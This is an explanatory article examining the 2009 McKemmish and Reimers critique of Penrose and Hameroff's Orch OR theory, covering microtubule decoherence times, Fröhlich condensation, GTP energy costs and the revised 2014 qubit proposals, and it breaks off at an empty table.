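# McKemmish and colleagues versus Penrose and Hameroff: can microtubules compute with quantum states?

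## What Orch OR claims and why it needs quantum states in the brain

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory of consciousness that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed in the mid-1990s. It holds that conscious moments are gravitational collapses of organised quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes that give neurons and other cells their shape. In 2009 McKemmish, Reimers, McKenzie, Mark and Hush argued in *Physical Review E* that the protein in these tubes cannot serve as the quantum bit the theory required. Hameroff and Penrose rejected the argument.

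In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human understanding is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce it, however much time and memory it has. In his view, known physics offers only computable processes and pure chance, so if understanding is physical, it must involve undiscovered physics. In *Consciousness in the universe*, a 2014 review of their theory, Hameroff and Penrose call the collapse of quantum states the only serious possibility for where this physics enters. The brain must then contain something that uses collapse, and all the biology in Orch OR depends on this conclusion.

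### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

A quantum system, such as an electron, can be in a superposition of two states, A and B. Physicists write this as w|A⟩ + z|B⟩, where w and z are complex numbers that weight the two states. While the system is isolated, the superposition evolves smoothly and predictably according to the Schrödinger equation. But measuring the system gives either A or B, with probabilities in the ratio |w|² to |z|². This jump is called the collapse, or reduction, of the quantum state, and physicists do not agree on what causes it.

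A qubit, or quantum bit, is a physical system with two distinguishable states that can also be in a superposition of both. In a quantum computer, many linked qubits evolve together, so a single process works on many combinations of values. A measurement at the end yields one definite result. The computation depends on coherence, meaning that the phase relations between the parts of the superposition survive. Contact with the surroundings destroys these relations, a process called decoherence.

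Decoherence is fast because it takes so little to cause it. The physicist Max Tegmark illustrates this with a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain barely moves it but carries away nearly all the information about where the grain was, which effectively destroys the superposition.

Penrose proposes objective reduction, in which a superposition collapses by itself, as a physical event, without an observer. Two states with different arrangements of mass bend space-time slightly differently, and Penrose regards a superposition of two space-time geometries as unstable. He separately conjectures that something non-computable can influence which alternative survives.

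This second conjecture makes decoherence a potentially fatal problem for the theory. If a quantum state in a neuron becomes entangled with the surrounding water and ions, the mass that moves in those surroundings triggers the collapse. The outcome is then random, and any non-computable influence is lost. Quantum effects of some kind occur in all matter, including cells, but Orch OR needs a large, organised superposition that stays isolated until its own gravity collapses it.

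### The gravitational clock

How long would that take? The Diósi–Penrose criterion, which also carries the name of the physicist Lajos Diósi because he had published a similar gravitational scheme, gives the average lifetime τ of a superposition:

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. For an object superposed in two positions, E_G is the energy needed to move two coinciding copies of the object apart to those positions, against the gravity between them. A larger displaced mass means a larger E_G and an earlier collapse. The lifetime is an average, as in radioactive decay.

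Hameroff and Penrose take τ from the brain. Electrical recordings show synchronised rhythms at around 40 cycles per second, which they treat as the best measurable correlate of consciousness, and at that rate each conscious moment gets 25 milliseconds. The criterion then requires

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) / (0.025 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

Nearly all of a protein's mass is in its atomic nuclei. Once the two copies of a superposed nucleus are about one nucleus-width apart, they no longer overlap, and moving them further apart adds little energy. Each nucleus therefore contributes roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius. For carbon, with a mass of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, this is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A single carbon nucleus could therefore stay superposed for about 300,000 years.

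Shortening the collapse time to 25 milliseconds takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. Tubulin, the protein of microtubules, comes in two-part units called dimers, each with the mass of roughly 9,000 carbon nuclei, so this requires about 4 × 10¹⁰ dimers. Penrose and Hameroff give 2 × 10¹⁰. The factor of two comes from rounding in their arithmetic and doesn't matter in an estimate this rough.

In answering critics, Hameroff and Penrose make a different error. They print E_G for this same case as roughly 10⁻²⁹ joules, about 2,400 times what their formula gives. A superposition with that much self-energy would last around ten microseconds. The correct value is even smaller compared with ordinary energies in a cell. The thermal energy of a single molecular motion at body temperature, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is a million million times larger. This raises the question of how so little energy could affect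 a protein. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E_G is an uncertainty in energy that determines how long the superposition lasts. It doesn't push on anything, so their scheme doesn't require it to compete with heat or chemistry. This answer is consistent as far as it goes, but it doesn't prevent heat from destroying the superposition before that time is up.

The criterion also does not predict how much of the brain takes part. Hameroff (1998), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, estimated 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, assumed that a tenth of them were coherent, and calculated that a 25-millisecond event would involve 20,000 neurons. The 2014 review estimates 10⁹ tubulins per neuron, assumes that one in a thousand is coherent, and also gets 20,000. The hundredfold increase in the tubulin count is cancelled by a hundredfold decrease in the assumed fraction. The result is close to other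 theorists' estimates of 10,000 or more neurons for a working group of brain cells, but because it depends so heavily on the assumed fraction, the agreement is weak evidence.

### Microtubules and the model of the 1990s

When Penrose wrote his first book on the subject, he had no candidate for the part of the brain that might do quantum computing. Hameroff's candidate was the microtubule, which he and his colleagues had spent the 1980s modelling as a classical computer inside the cell. The two men began working together in the early 1990s.

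A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. It holds the cell in shape and serves as a track along which motor proteins carry cargo. Its wall usually consists of 13 columns of tubulin dimers, packed in a slightly twisted lattice in which each dimer has six nearest neighbours. A dimer is 8 nanometres long and consists of two similar halves, alpha and beta tubulin. It binds GTP, a small molecule that carries chemical energy. The conversion of GTP to GDP, called GTP hydrolysis, releases energy and helps control whether the microtubule stays together. Hameroff and Penrose were drawn to the regular lattice, the abundance of microtubules in neurons and the hollow core, where a quantum state might be shielded.

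In their model, the protein tubulin switches between two shapes, called conformational states. A pair of electrons controls the switch from a pocket inside the protein that water can't reach. The electrons shift position under London forces, weak attractions that arise when a brief separation of charge in one electron cloud induces another in a neighbouring cloud. The tubulin dimer has one shape when the electrons are towards one end of the pocket and the other shape when they are towards the other end, so it can represent one bit.

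As quantum objects, the electrons can also be in a superposition of both positions. Hameroff reasoned that, because the protein's shape follows the electrons, an isolated protein would then be in a superposition of both shapes, and the bit would become a qubit. Experimenters had seen a change of shape in single chains of tubulin, where one half of a dimer tilted by 27 degrees. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledged that no one yet knew whether this could happen in the wall of a complete microtubule, where each dimer has other dimers on every side.

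The dimers then compute together. Each carries an electric dipole, a separation of positive and negative charge, so the states of its six neighbours affect it. In computer simulations of the classical version, each dimer updated its state every nanosecond or less according to the net force from those neighbours, and patterns travelled along the tube. Orch OR adds a quantum mode in which superposed dimers evolve as one state across many microtubules and, by tunnelling through the junctions between cells, across many neurons.

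Orch OR needs a mechanism to sustain this state. Penrose and Hameroff invoked Fröhlich condensation, a predicted effect in which energy fed into many coupled vibrations gathers in the one with the lowest frequency, to keep the dimers in step. They proposed that the microtubule is shielded partly by layers of ordered water around it, but mainly by a cycle in the surrounding cell fluid. A mesh of the protein actin would set into a gel and isolate the microtubule while it computed, then liquefy so that the microtubule could exchange signals with the rest of the cell. This cycle might repeat 40 times a second.

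In Orch OR, superposition builds up until it reaches the gravitational threshold, then the whole state collapses at once, leaving each dimer in one definite shape. That instant is the conscious moment, and the new pattern of shapes then adjusts synapses by classical means. In Hameroff's example, a person glimpses a familiar woman. Three possible names coexist in superposition during 25 milliseconds of preconscious processing, then the state collapses and the person recognises her as Carol. "Orchestrated" refers to other proteins, attached along the microtubule, that tune the process and so shape the possible outcomes.

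The superposed tubulin shapes were part of the proposal itself rather than an illustration of it. In their 1996 paper *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, Hameroff and Penrose assumed a "macroscopic coherent superposition of quantum-coupled tubulin conformational states" across significant volumes of the brain. They proposed that the collapse of this superposition selects a pattern of tubulin conformations.

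The calculation also used the change of shape. They supposed that it moves the protein's mass by 0.2 nanometres, a tenth of the radius of half a dimer, and worked out the self-energy in three ways to find how many tubulins are needed for a collapse after 500 milliseconds. Treating the protein as smooth spheres gave 6 × 10¹³ tubulins, treating it as separate protons and neutrons gave 5 × 10⁹, and treating it as carbon nuclei gave 10⁹. They kept the last figure because the treatment with the most energy per dimer determines how soon collapse happens. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, a twentieth of the time, needs 20 times as many tubulins, which gives the 2 × 10¹⁰.

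### The quarrel over coherence times

The first numerical attack left the protein's shapes alone and asked how long any quantum state could survive around a microtubule. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, which appeared in *Physical Review E* in April 2000, took as the quantum object a kink, a travelling boundary at which the dipoles of the tubulins flip direction. Earlier work on microtubules had given such a kink a charge of nearly a thousand electrons' worth, from the calcium ions gathered around it. Tegmark supposed that the kink is in two places at once, separated by at least the 24-nanometre width of the tube. A nearby ion in the cell fluid feels a slightly different electric force from each version of the kink, so its motion comes to record where the kink is. The time this takes is roughly

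τ ~ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s),

where ε₀ is the electric constant, a the distance to the ion, m the ion's mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of elementary charges q in the kink, and s the separation between its two positions. At body temperature, with the closest ion some 26 nanometres from the centre of the tube, the result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. That is eleven orders of magnitude short of 25 milliseconds. Tegmark counted only the one ion and ignored collisions with water, both of which favour the quantum side.

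Hameroff and two physicists, Hagan and Tuszyński, replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (*Physical Review E*, 2002). They objected that Tegmark had refuted a model nobody held. The kink he analyzed belonged to a classical theory of energy transport, whereas Orch OR proposes that the conformational states of individual dimers are in superposition.

They used Tegmark's method with different inputs. Since ions in the cell fluid screen exposed charge within about a nanometre, they replaced the charged kink with tubulin's electric dipole, whose influence falls off faster with distance. They assumed, conservatively, that the watery medium weakens electric forces by a factor of 10. They also cut the separation from 24 nanometres to the size of an atomic nucleus, a few millionths of a nanometre, arguing that the gravitational criterion needs no more. These changes raised the calculated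 coherence time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

Even this coherence time is at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. Hagan and colleagues calculated that coherence could last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if the actin gel kept stray ions hundreds of nanometres away from a bundle of microtubules. They also suggested that a steady supply of metabolic energy might restore coherence faster than the surroundings destroy it, much as a laser works at room temperature. Nobody had measured either effect in a neuron. Only the longest estimates meet the theory's original requirement, and they depend on shielding that the theory itself had postulated.

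Tegmark also made a broader argument that doesn't depend on kinks. If the firing of neurons is related to experience, a quantum system that takes part in experience has to communicate with neurons. He estimated that a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing decoheres in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Hagan and colleagues accept that neurons can't be in such superpositions. They propose that the gel cycle avoids the problem by alternately isolating the quantum system and letting it communicate with neurons.

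One of their objections was that, under the formula, coherence times shrink towards zero as the temperature falls, whereas in experiments cold protects quantum states. In *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), Rosa and Faber traced this to an approximation that fails near absolute zero and derived a different expression for low temperatures, in which coherence times grow as the temperature drops. Tegmark's formula still holds at body temperature. The dipole version is less reliable than it looks, because the derivation assumes that decoherence is much faster than the object's own motion, and Hagan and colleagues themselves point out that their longer times violate this assumption.

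Most of the disagreement comes from the separation s. Changing it from 24 nanometres to the width of a nucleus accounts for about seven of the eight or nine orders of magnitude between the two results. Rosa and Faber put Tegmark's distances back into the dipole formula and got only about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. They still gave quantum theory a role in the brain, and proposed that decoherence, rather than gravity, produces the conscious moment.

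Hagan and colleagues rightly object that Tegmark's separation is too large for a superposition of protein shapes. But they use the smallest displacement that would satisfy Orch OR's gravitational criterion, whereas in the 1996 version of the theory the change of shape moved tubulin's mass by 0.2 nanometres, some 80,000 times as far. The larger displacement hardly affects the timing of gravitational collapse, because a nucleus that has moved by its own width contributes about the same energy however much further it goes. But it greatly shortens the coherence time, which is inversely proportional to the separation. At 0.2 nanometres, their estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds would fall to roughly a nanosecond or less, so a tubulin that changes shape as the 1996 theory describes can't stay coherent for as long as they calculate.

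## The 2009 case against tubulin as a quantum bit

Participants in the dispute over coherence times had assumed that tubulin can switch between two shapes inside a microtubule. In August 2009, McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues argued against that assumption in *Penrose-Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness is not biologically feasible*. Reimers, a chemist at the University of Sydney, told Lisa Zyga, for *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009), that the team had originally planned to simulate the protein's motion in full and give Penrose and Hameroff a better-justified model. But they found that the theory lacked a chemical account of which atoms move, and how, to make the qubit.

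For tubulin to serve as Orch OR's qubit, three conditions must all hold. The protein must be able to switch back and forth between its two shapes while in the wall of a microtubule. A superposition of the shapes must stay coherent long enough to compute. Coherence must also spread over a great many dimers, since a single dimer would take decades to undergo gravitational collapse on its own. McKemmish and colleagues argued that tubulin fails the first two conditions and did not address the third.

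### A switch that runs one way

The large shape change known in tubulin accompanies GTP hydrolysis. A free dimer carrying GTP joins the end of a growing microtubule, and the GTP on its beta half later loses a phosphate group and becomes GDP. A dimer with GDP tends to bend, but its neighbours in the wall hold it nearly straight, and the strain stays in the lattice until the tube comes apart and its columns peel outwards. To return to its original state, the dimer has to swap its GDP for GTP. It can do so only when it is free, because in the wall the next dimer in the column covers the binding site.

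The change is therefore practically irreversible inside the tube, and a dimer must leave to complete a full cycle. A growing microtubule adds roughly 5 to 30 dimers per second. With 13 dimers in each 8-nanometre layer, a tube 10 micrometres long contains 1,250 layers and about 16,000 dimers. Replacing them all takes 9 minutes at the faster rate and 54 minutes at the slower one. Orch OR needs the dimers to switch many times within 25 milliseconds, so even a single cycle is at least 20,000 times too slow. Microtubules can shrink much faster than they grow, but shrinking destroys the lattice that is supposed to compute.

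These figures are probably generous for the brain. Earlier critics had pointed out that colchicine, a gout drug that stops microtubules from reassembling, doesn't make patients unconscious. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the drug doesn't reach the brain, and that microtubules in neurons don't disassemble and reassemble. If they are right about the second point, tubulin in a neuron hardly goes through the GTP cycle.

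The switch is irreversible as well as slow. A qubit's two states must belong to one isolated system that can pass from either state to the other without leaving a trace. Hydrolysis releases heat and a phosphate ion into the cell fluid, and the ion's departure leaves a record of the reaction, just as a rebounding water molecule carries a record of the position of Tegmark's grain. Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) later summarized the objection in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*, stating that the qubit requires a vibration, whereas the switch is an irreversible chemical reaction.

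The 2009 paper also questioned what triggers the protein's change of shape. In the 1990s model, mobile electrons in a pocket of the protein shift position, and the protein changes shape in response. The flat carbon rings of certain amino acids are the natural place to find such electrons. But the mobile electrons of a benzene ring already spread over the whole ring, so they have no two separate positions to switch between. This objection is correct for one ring, but it leaves open what a group of rings could do, since London forces act between neighbouring rings.

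The GTP argument rules out the large change of shape that gave the bit two distinct values, which Hameroff and Penrose dropped from their proposal in 2014. It doesn't rule out smaller movements. Every protein jiggles constantly, and tubulin's atoms could still shift by the width of a nucleus, the displacement Hagan and colleagues used to get their longer coherence times.

### Why gathered energy is not coherence

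Penrose and Hameroff relied on Fröhlich condensation to keep the dimers in step. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who predicted the effect in 1968, modelled a large molecule with a steady supply of energy as a set of vibrations, or modes, each of which holds its energy in equal packets called quanta. If nᵢ is the average number of quanta in mode i, it changes at the rate

dnᵢ/dt = sᵢ − φ[nᵢe^(ħωᵢ/kT) − (nᵢ + 1)] − χ Σⱼ[nᵢ(1 + nⱼ)e^(ħωᵢ/kT) − nⱼ(1 + nᵢ)e^(ħωⱼ/kT)].

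Here sᵢ is the rate at which the source supplies quanta, ωᵢ is the mode's frequency and kT is the thermal energy of the surroundings. The φ term describes the exchange of single quanta with the surroundings, which pulls each mode back towards its normal thermal level. The χ term moves quanta from one mode to another while the surroundings absorb or supply the energy difference. Quanta are more likely to move to lower frequencies than to higher ones. Once the total supply passes a threshold, the higher modes can't lose their surplus fast enough and it builds up in the lowest mode. If χ is zero, no condensation occurs, however strong the supply.

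The pile-up resembles Bose–Einstein condensation, in which atoms cooled almost to absolute zero gather in one quantum state. This made Fröhlich's effect attractive as a source of coherence in warm tissue. But the equation gives only the number of quanta and contains no phases. A vibration can hold a great deal of energy without having a stable phase. The same is true of light from a bright lamp behind a narrow colour filter, whereas laser light also has a stable phase.

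Reimers, McKemmish and the same colleagues worked out what this means for Orch OR in a companion paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also in 2009. They combined calculations with simulations, including one that represented a microtubule as a single chain of dimers. They divided Fröhlich condensates into three types. In a weak condensate, the lowest mode gains enough extra energy to affect chemical reactions. In a strong condensate, it takes a very large share of the energy. Orch OR needs the third type, a coherent condensate, in which all this energy is in a single quantum state.

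The results counted against the theory. Zyga reports that the vibrations in weak and strong condensates are incoherent, that a coherent condensate loses its coherence in less than one vibrational period, and that forming one takes temperatures of up to 100 million kelvin. Nardecchia (2018), summarising the work, notes that the coherent type also does not appear in the Wu–Austin Hamiltonian, the standard microscopic model from which Fröhlich's equation follows. Reimers and colleagues calculated that even for condensation to have significant classical effects at room temperature, parts of the system would have to be hotter than 500 kelvin.

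### The energy bill

Microtubules use GTP as an energy source, so McKemmish and colleagues estimated how much of it coherent condensation would require. They put the minimum at 10¹² reactions per second in each dimer, about ten orders of magnitude above the observed rate. Their turnover figures suggest an even larger gap. If a dimer hydrolyses one GTP per stay in a 10-micrometre microtubule, it undergoes at most one reaction every nine minutes, nearly fifteen orders of magnitude below the required rate.

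The fuel, GTP, couldn't arrive that fast either. A protein in a cell collides about a million times per second with ATP, a more abundant relative of GTP, according to *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* (Gori, Franzosi and colleagues, 2026). Each dimer would have to use fuel a million times faster than the fuel reaches it.

GTP, like ATP, releases about 0.5 electronvolts per reaction in a cell, so 10¹² reactions per second come to about 8 × 10⁻⁸ watts per dimer. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a neuron has 10⁹ dimers, which brings the total to about 80 watts per neuron, while a whole brain runs on about 20 watts.

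Orch OR's defenders could object that only a small fraction of the dimers need to take part. By the theory's own estimate, a 25-millisecond event involves 2 × 10¹⁰ dimers, and supplying those alone would still take about 1,600 watts, 80 times the brain's entire power budget. Gori and colleagues, who think that metabolism may well drive Fröhlich condensation in cells, estimate that ATP could deliver around 10⁻¹⁵ watts to a protein, about 80 million times less than coherent condensation would need per dimer.

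Microtubules may still support the weak type. The Czech physicist Jiří Pokorný had measured an emission from them at 8.085 megahertz, and Reimers and colleagues accepted that it might come from a weak condensate. The quanta of such a slow vibration are so small that body heat alone keeps about 800,000 of them in the mode. A moderate excess over that number is enough for weak condensation and would produce a signal at one frequency. A strong condensate would need far more energy in the mode than GTP supplies, and a peak in a spectrum can't show that the energy occupies a single quantum state. If coherence lasts for less than one vibration, as the companion paper found, it lasts less than 0.12 microseconds at this frequency, while a 25-millisecond event would need it to last about 200,000 times longer.

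Hameroff and Penrose object that the critics modelled the microtubule as a chain, in which each dimer has two neighbours, whereas a dimer in a real microtubule has six. They cite an earlier simulation by Samsonovich and colleagues, who treated the wall as a two-dimensional lattice with its opposite edges joined. In that simulation, the Fröhlich vibrations were strongest at separate points, in a regular pattern that matched the places where other proteins attach to real microtubules.

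The objection has some merit, since the arrangement of the dimers affects which modes exist and how they exchange energy, and a chain could easily miss patterns that a surface supports. But the match concerns where vibrations are strong and provides no evidence that they share a quantum phase. Adding a second dimension also doesn't supply any more GTP. Hameroff and Penrose describe strong condensates as quantum, whereas in Zyga's account of the classification both the weak and strong types are incoherent.

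### How far the conclusion reaches

McKemmish and colleagues used the chemistry of GTP and measured growth rates to argue directly against the shape-switching qubit that Penrose and Hameroff had published. They also drew the much broader conclusion that no revision of the proposal could work, but they had weaker evidence for this.

In a March 2009 conference abstract, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues wrote that "no biologically feasible reformation" of the proposal could produce a quantum processor. In their August paper, which has the same title, they ruled out any reformation "based on known physical paradigms". The later wording leaves room for undiscovered physics, which Penrose's theory depends on. But this exception is narrower than it seems, because Penrose's new physics acts only at the moment of collapse, and until then ordinary decoherence still threatens the superposition.

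The case has a bigger gap within known physics, because refuting Fröhlich condensation does not rule out every other mechanism for coherence. It did leave Orch OR without a mechanism, since the theory then offered no other. Reimers told Zyga that, strictly, the team had shown that Fröhlich condensation couldn't produce the required coherence, and that the challenge was to find another process that could. He thought this unlikely because coherence in comparable systems, such as the light-harvesting machinery of photosynthesis, lasts only a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Reimers and colleagues later estimated that coherence lasts between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds in processes that involve the motion of electrons. Even the upper end is almost a billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

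That is a strong reason to doubt any qubit made of moving electrons or changing shapes, but it has less bearing on other kinds. For example, the magnetic spins of atomic nuclei in a liquid can keep their phase for seconds at room temperature, and arguments about GTP or protein vibrations don't apply to them. Hameroff and Penrose added spins to their list of possible qubits in 2014. The 2009 paper didn't settle whether a microtubule could compute with spins.

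### Fröhlich condensation in the laboratory

When the critics wrote, nobody had clearly observed a Fröhlich condensate of any type. Several groups have since reported condensates in proteins, though none has shown the coherent type.

The first report, *Terahertz radiation induces non-thermal structural changes associated with Fröhlich condensation* (2015), came from a team in Sweden and Germany. The team shone radiation of 0.4 terahertz (400 billion cycles per second) on crystals of lysozyme, a protein from egg white, and used X-rays to look for changes in its structure. One long helix appeared slightly compressed. From the small amount of energy the crystal absorbed, the team inferred that the vibration took microseconds to milliseconds to turn into heat, rather than the nanoseconds they had expected.

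AIP Publishing (2015), which publishes the journal, called the state "quantum coherent-like". In *Cellular effects of terahertz waves*, Cherkasova, Serdyukov and colleagues (2021) treat the experiment as the first observation of Fröhlich condensation in a protein. The experiment's time scale is surprisingly close to what Orch OR requires. But this is how long the vibration keeps its energy, a time inferred indirectly, and a vibration can lose its phase long before its energy. The X-ray images show where electrons are on average and contain no information about the phase.

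The most detailed evidence comes from proteins in solution. Nardecchia and co-workers attached five or six dye molecules to each molecule of bovine serum albumin, a blood protein, and lit the solution with a blue laser. The dye passes part of the energy it absorbs to the protein as vibration. After several minutes, two laboratories with different detectors found an absorption line at 0.314 terahertz. It appeared only when the dye was bound to the protein and the laser was on, and only above a threshold of laser power. An elastic ball of the protein's size and stiffness would have almost the same frequency in its slowest shape-changing vibration.

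A second protein, R-phycoerythrin from red algae, gave a more telling result. It harvests light with 38 pigments of its own, so it needs no added dye. According to Gori and colleagues, some of whom took part in both experiments, a line at 71 gigahertz (0.071 terahertz) appeared after about a minute of illumination. A second line, at 96 gigahertz, appeared after about 15 minutes, when the first had stopped growing. Fröhlich's equation predicts this order, since surplus energy fills the lowest mode first. The illuminated proteins also clustered suddenly when the average distance between them fell below a threshold, and dispersed within seconds when the laser was off, as if the vibrations had caused a long-range attraction. The experimenters did not measure the local rise in temperature directly, but steady heating would not easily explain such a sharp threshold.

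These experiments weaken one part of the 2009 case by suggesting that strong condensation may be easier to reach than Reimers and colleagues thought. In newer simulations that Gori and colleagues review, it occurs with the surroundings at 300 kelvin, although the energy source in such models is much hotter. Neither result strengthens the case for coherence. Gori and colleagues describe condensation as classical, because at these frequencies heat alone gives each vibration many quanta, and they leave possible quantum corrections to future work.

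The width of the albumin line is about a fiftieth of its frequency, which implies that the vibration keeps its phase for roughly 50 picoseconds. The true time could be longer if different molecules vibrate at slightly different frequencies, but it would have to be 500 million times longer to reach 25 milliseconds. Zhang, Agarwal and Scully (2019), in *Quantum fluctuations in Fröhlich condensate of molecular vibrations driven far from equilibrium*, developed a quantum theory of the condensate and predicted that condensation would lengthen the lifetime of albumin's vibration about tenfold at room temperature. Even *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025), which is favorable to quantum computing in microtubules, gives Fröhlich's coherence time as only 1 to 10 picoseconds.

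The evidence for this vibration is weaker in microtubules than in albumin and R-phycoerythrin. *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes* (2021) reports X-ray scattering measurements of dissolved albumin and microtubules irradiated with terahertz waves. The measurements showed no change in the overall structure of either at any frequency or power tested, though they could have missed small local changes. The positive results in solution all depend on a laser, and nobody has yet identified how ATP or GTP could drive the same vibration, or observed it in a living cell.

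## Hameroff and Penrose's replies and the evidence for the revised theory

In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose conceded the main chemical point of the 2009 case, that driving synchronised shape changes with GTP would take too much energy and produce too much heat. But they denied that Orch OR needs such changes, and described their early accounts of tubulin flexing between two shapes as "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading". In the revised theory, the direction of an electric or magnetic dipole in the electron clouds inside tubulin represents the bit. Atomic nuclei still have to move, but only by about 2.5 femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), roughly the size of a carbon nucleus.

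They also accepted the objection about single benzene rings, but replied that tubulin contains 32 suitable rings, most of them within a nanometre or two of another ring. In the revised theory, these rings form "quantum channels" that wind around the microtubule from one dimer to the next.

### Clarification or withdrawal

Hameroff had changed his description of the qubit in stages. In *Clarifying the Tubulin bit/qubit* (2010), a talk at a Google workshop, he still presented individual tubulin proteins as bits that switch between alternative states. *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (2012) described those states as dipoles and added a second kind of bit, a helical path through the lattice, but still gave the duration of a conscious moment as 25 milliseconds. *Quantum mathematical cognition requires quantum brain biology* (2013) described the qubit as a collective dipole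 spread over many neighbouring electron clouds. The 2014 review added electron spin, which Hameroff and Penrose said they now favoured, and possibly nuclear spin.

There is some support for calling this a clarification. Electrons in water-free pockets controlled the switch in the 1990s model too, and the 2002 reply to Tegmark already used a separation the size of a nucleus. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’*, even says that every Orch OR calculation used femtometre separations. Yet the same article describes an early calculation in which the whole protein separates from itself by about a nanometre. Penrose and Hameroff didn't use that result, but they had clearly considered a protein in two shapes. The 1996 paper also identified superposed conformational states as what collapses. Reimers and colleagues are therefore right to call the change a withdrawal, at least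 for the qubit.

Reimers and colleagues point out that the old qubit acted on the cell through large changes in the microtubule's structure, and was linked to gravity through the mass that those changes displaced. An electric dipole can still affect its neighbours, but its link to gravity is much weaker. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that moving an electron by a nanometre might shift a nearby carbon nucleus by a few femtometres. They admit that the effect on nuclei is "less clear" for spins. Nuclear spins keep their phase well, but flipping one moves almost no mass, so it would do little to trigger the collapse.

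Even the electric version may displace too little. The gravitational calculation treats each nucleus as a sharply located ball, whereas quantum motion spreads the position of a carbon nucleus in a molecule over a few picometres, more than a thousand times the proposed shift. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge a "large uncertainty" about how smeared out the nuclei are. If the criterion uses the smeared mass, two copies shifted by 2.5 femtometres overlap almost completely, and the energy per nucleus falls by a factor of

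R³ / (a d²) ≈ (4,000 fm)³ / (2.5 fm × (2.5 fm)²) ≈ 4 × 10⁹,

where R is the spread, a the nuclear radius and d the shift. A 25-millisecond collapse would then take nearly 10²⁰ dimers, about as many as the whole brain contains on their figures. The old change of shape moved nuclei much further than their spread, so smearing would have reduced its energy only about 1,600-fold. By giving up the large movement, the theory escapes the GTP objection and becomes far more dependent on how sharply nuclei are located.

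### The demand for a definite qubit

Reimers and colleagues published their comment on the review in the same journal. They argued that London-force dipoles are fluctuations, not states. A qubit needs states that the system can be put into and later found in. Using two rings instead of one doesn't provide such states, because a pair of rings can have a single lowest-energy state in which the fluctuations of both are already correlated.

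They found the magnetic options even less specific. Hameroff and Penrose had not explained how to construct the magnetic states or decouple them from the motion of the nuclei, and had not named the nuclei whose spins would hold the information. Reimers and colleagues set three requirements for any serious model:

- a precise description of the qubit's quantum states
- a mechanism that entangles them, including what counts as a measurement inside the cell
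- a way to keep them coherent for the required time.

They credited the 1990s theory with meeting the first of these, because it had specified a qubit that others could test, and they had tested it.

Hameroff and Penrose answered in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014). According to Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a hostile 2015 blog post, they proposed the helical pathway as the qubit, compared it to a topological qubit, and said it had been introduced into the theory in 2002. The dipoles along the helix point one way in one state and the opposite way in the other, and the qubit is a superposition of the two states. Hameroff replied at length under the post, insisting that he and Penrose had already answered every criticism and explained the qubit in detail in their published reply.

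The helix provides two distinct alternatives, which "London forces" alone can't do. Showing that they are stable quantum states would require knowing their energies, the barrier between them and the rate at which one turns into the other. The comparison with topological qubits is also limited. A true topological qubit stores information in a global pattern that a local disturbance can't easily change. Hameroff conceded in the exchange that the microtubule version is "not topological in the strict sense, but geometric", so it can't be assumed to have the same protection.

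The geometry is in dispute. The helices Hameroff and Penrose prefer belong to the A-lattice, in which the alpha half of each dimer sits beside the beta half of its sideways neighbour. Studies of mouse brains found mostly the B-lattice, in which alpha sits beside alpha and beta beside beta. Hameroff and Penrose respond that these microtubules contain several seams with the A arrangement, that Orch OR may need only patches of it, and that B-lattices might also work, though less efficiently.

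### Forty beats per second

In the review's most original proposal, Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the brain's 40-hertz rhythm might be a beat between two much faster oscillations, like the slow pulsing of two piano strings slightly out of tune. A superposition would then not have to last 25 milliseconds.

A quantum state of definite energy E oscillates at a frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant. Adding two such states with slightly different energies gives

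eⁱᵃ + eⁱᵇ = 2eⁱ⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ᐟ² cos((a − b)/2),

where a = −E₁t/ħ and b = −E₂t/ħ. The first factor oscillates rapidly at the average frequency. The cosine varies slowly, and makes the probability of finding the system in one place or another rise and fall at |E₁ − E₂|/h. With frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, the difference is 40 hertz. Coherence might then have to last only about 10⁻⁸ seconds, because collapse no longer has to wait for a full beat.

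This greatly reduces the decoherence problem. The gap between the coherence time the theory requires and the critics' upper figure of 30 picoseconds for electronic processes shrinks from nearly nine orders of magnitude to less than three. But under the Diósi–Penrose criterion, a collapse 2.5 million times sooner requires 2.5 million times the gravitational self-energy, and so 2.5 million times as much tubulin. The table uses the theory's own figures of 10⁹ dimers per neuron, with one in a thousand taking part.

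| Time to collapse | Dimers needed | Neurons needed | Multiple of 30 picoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
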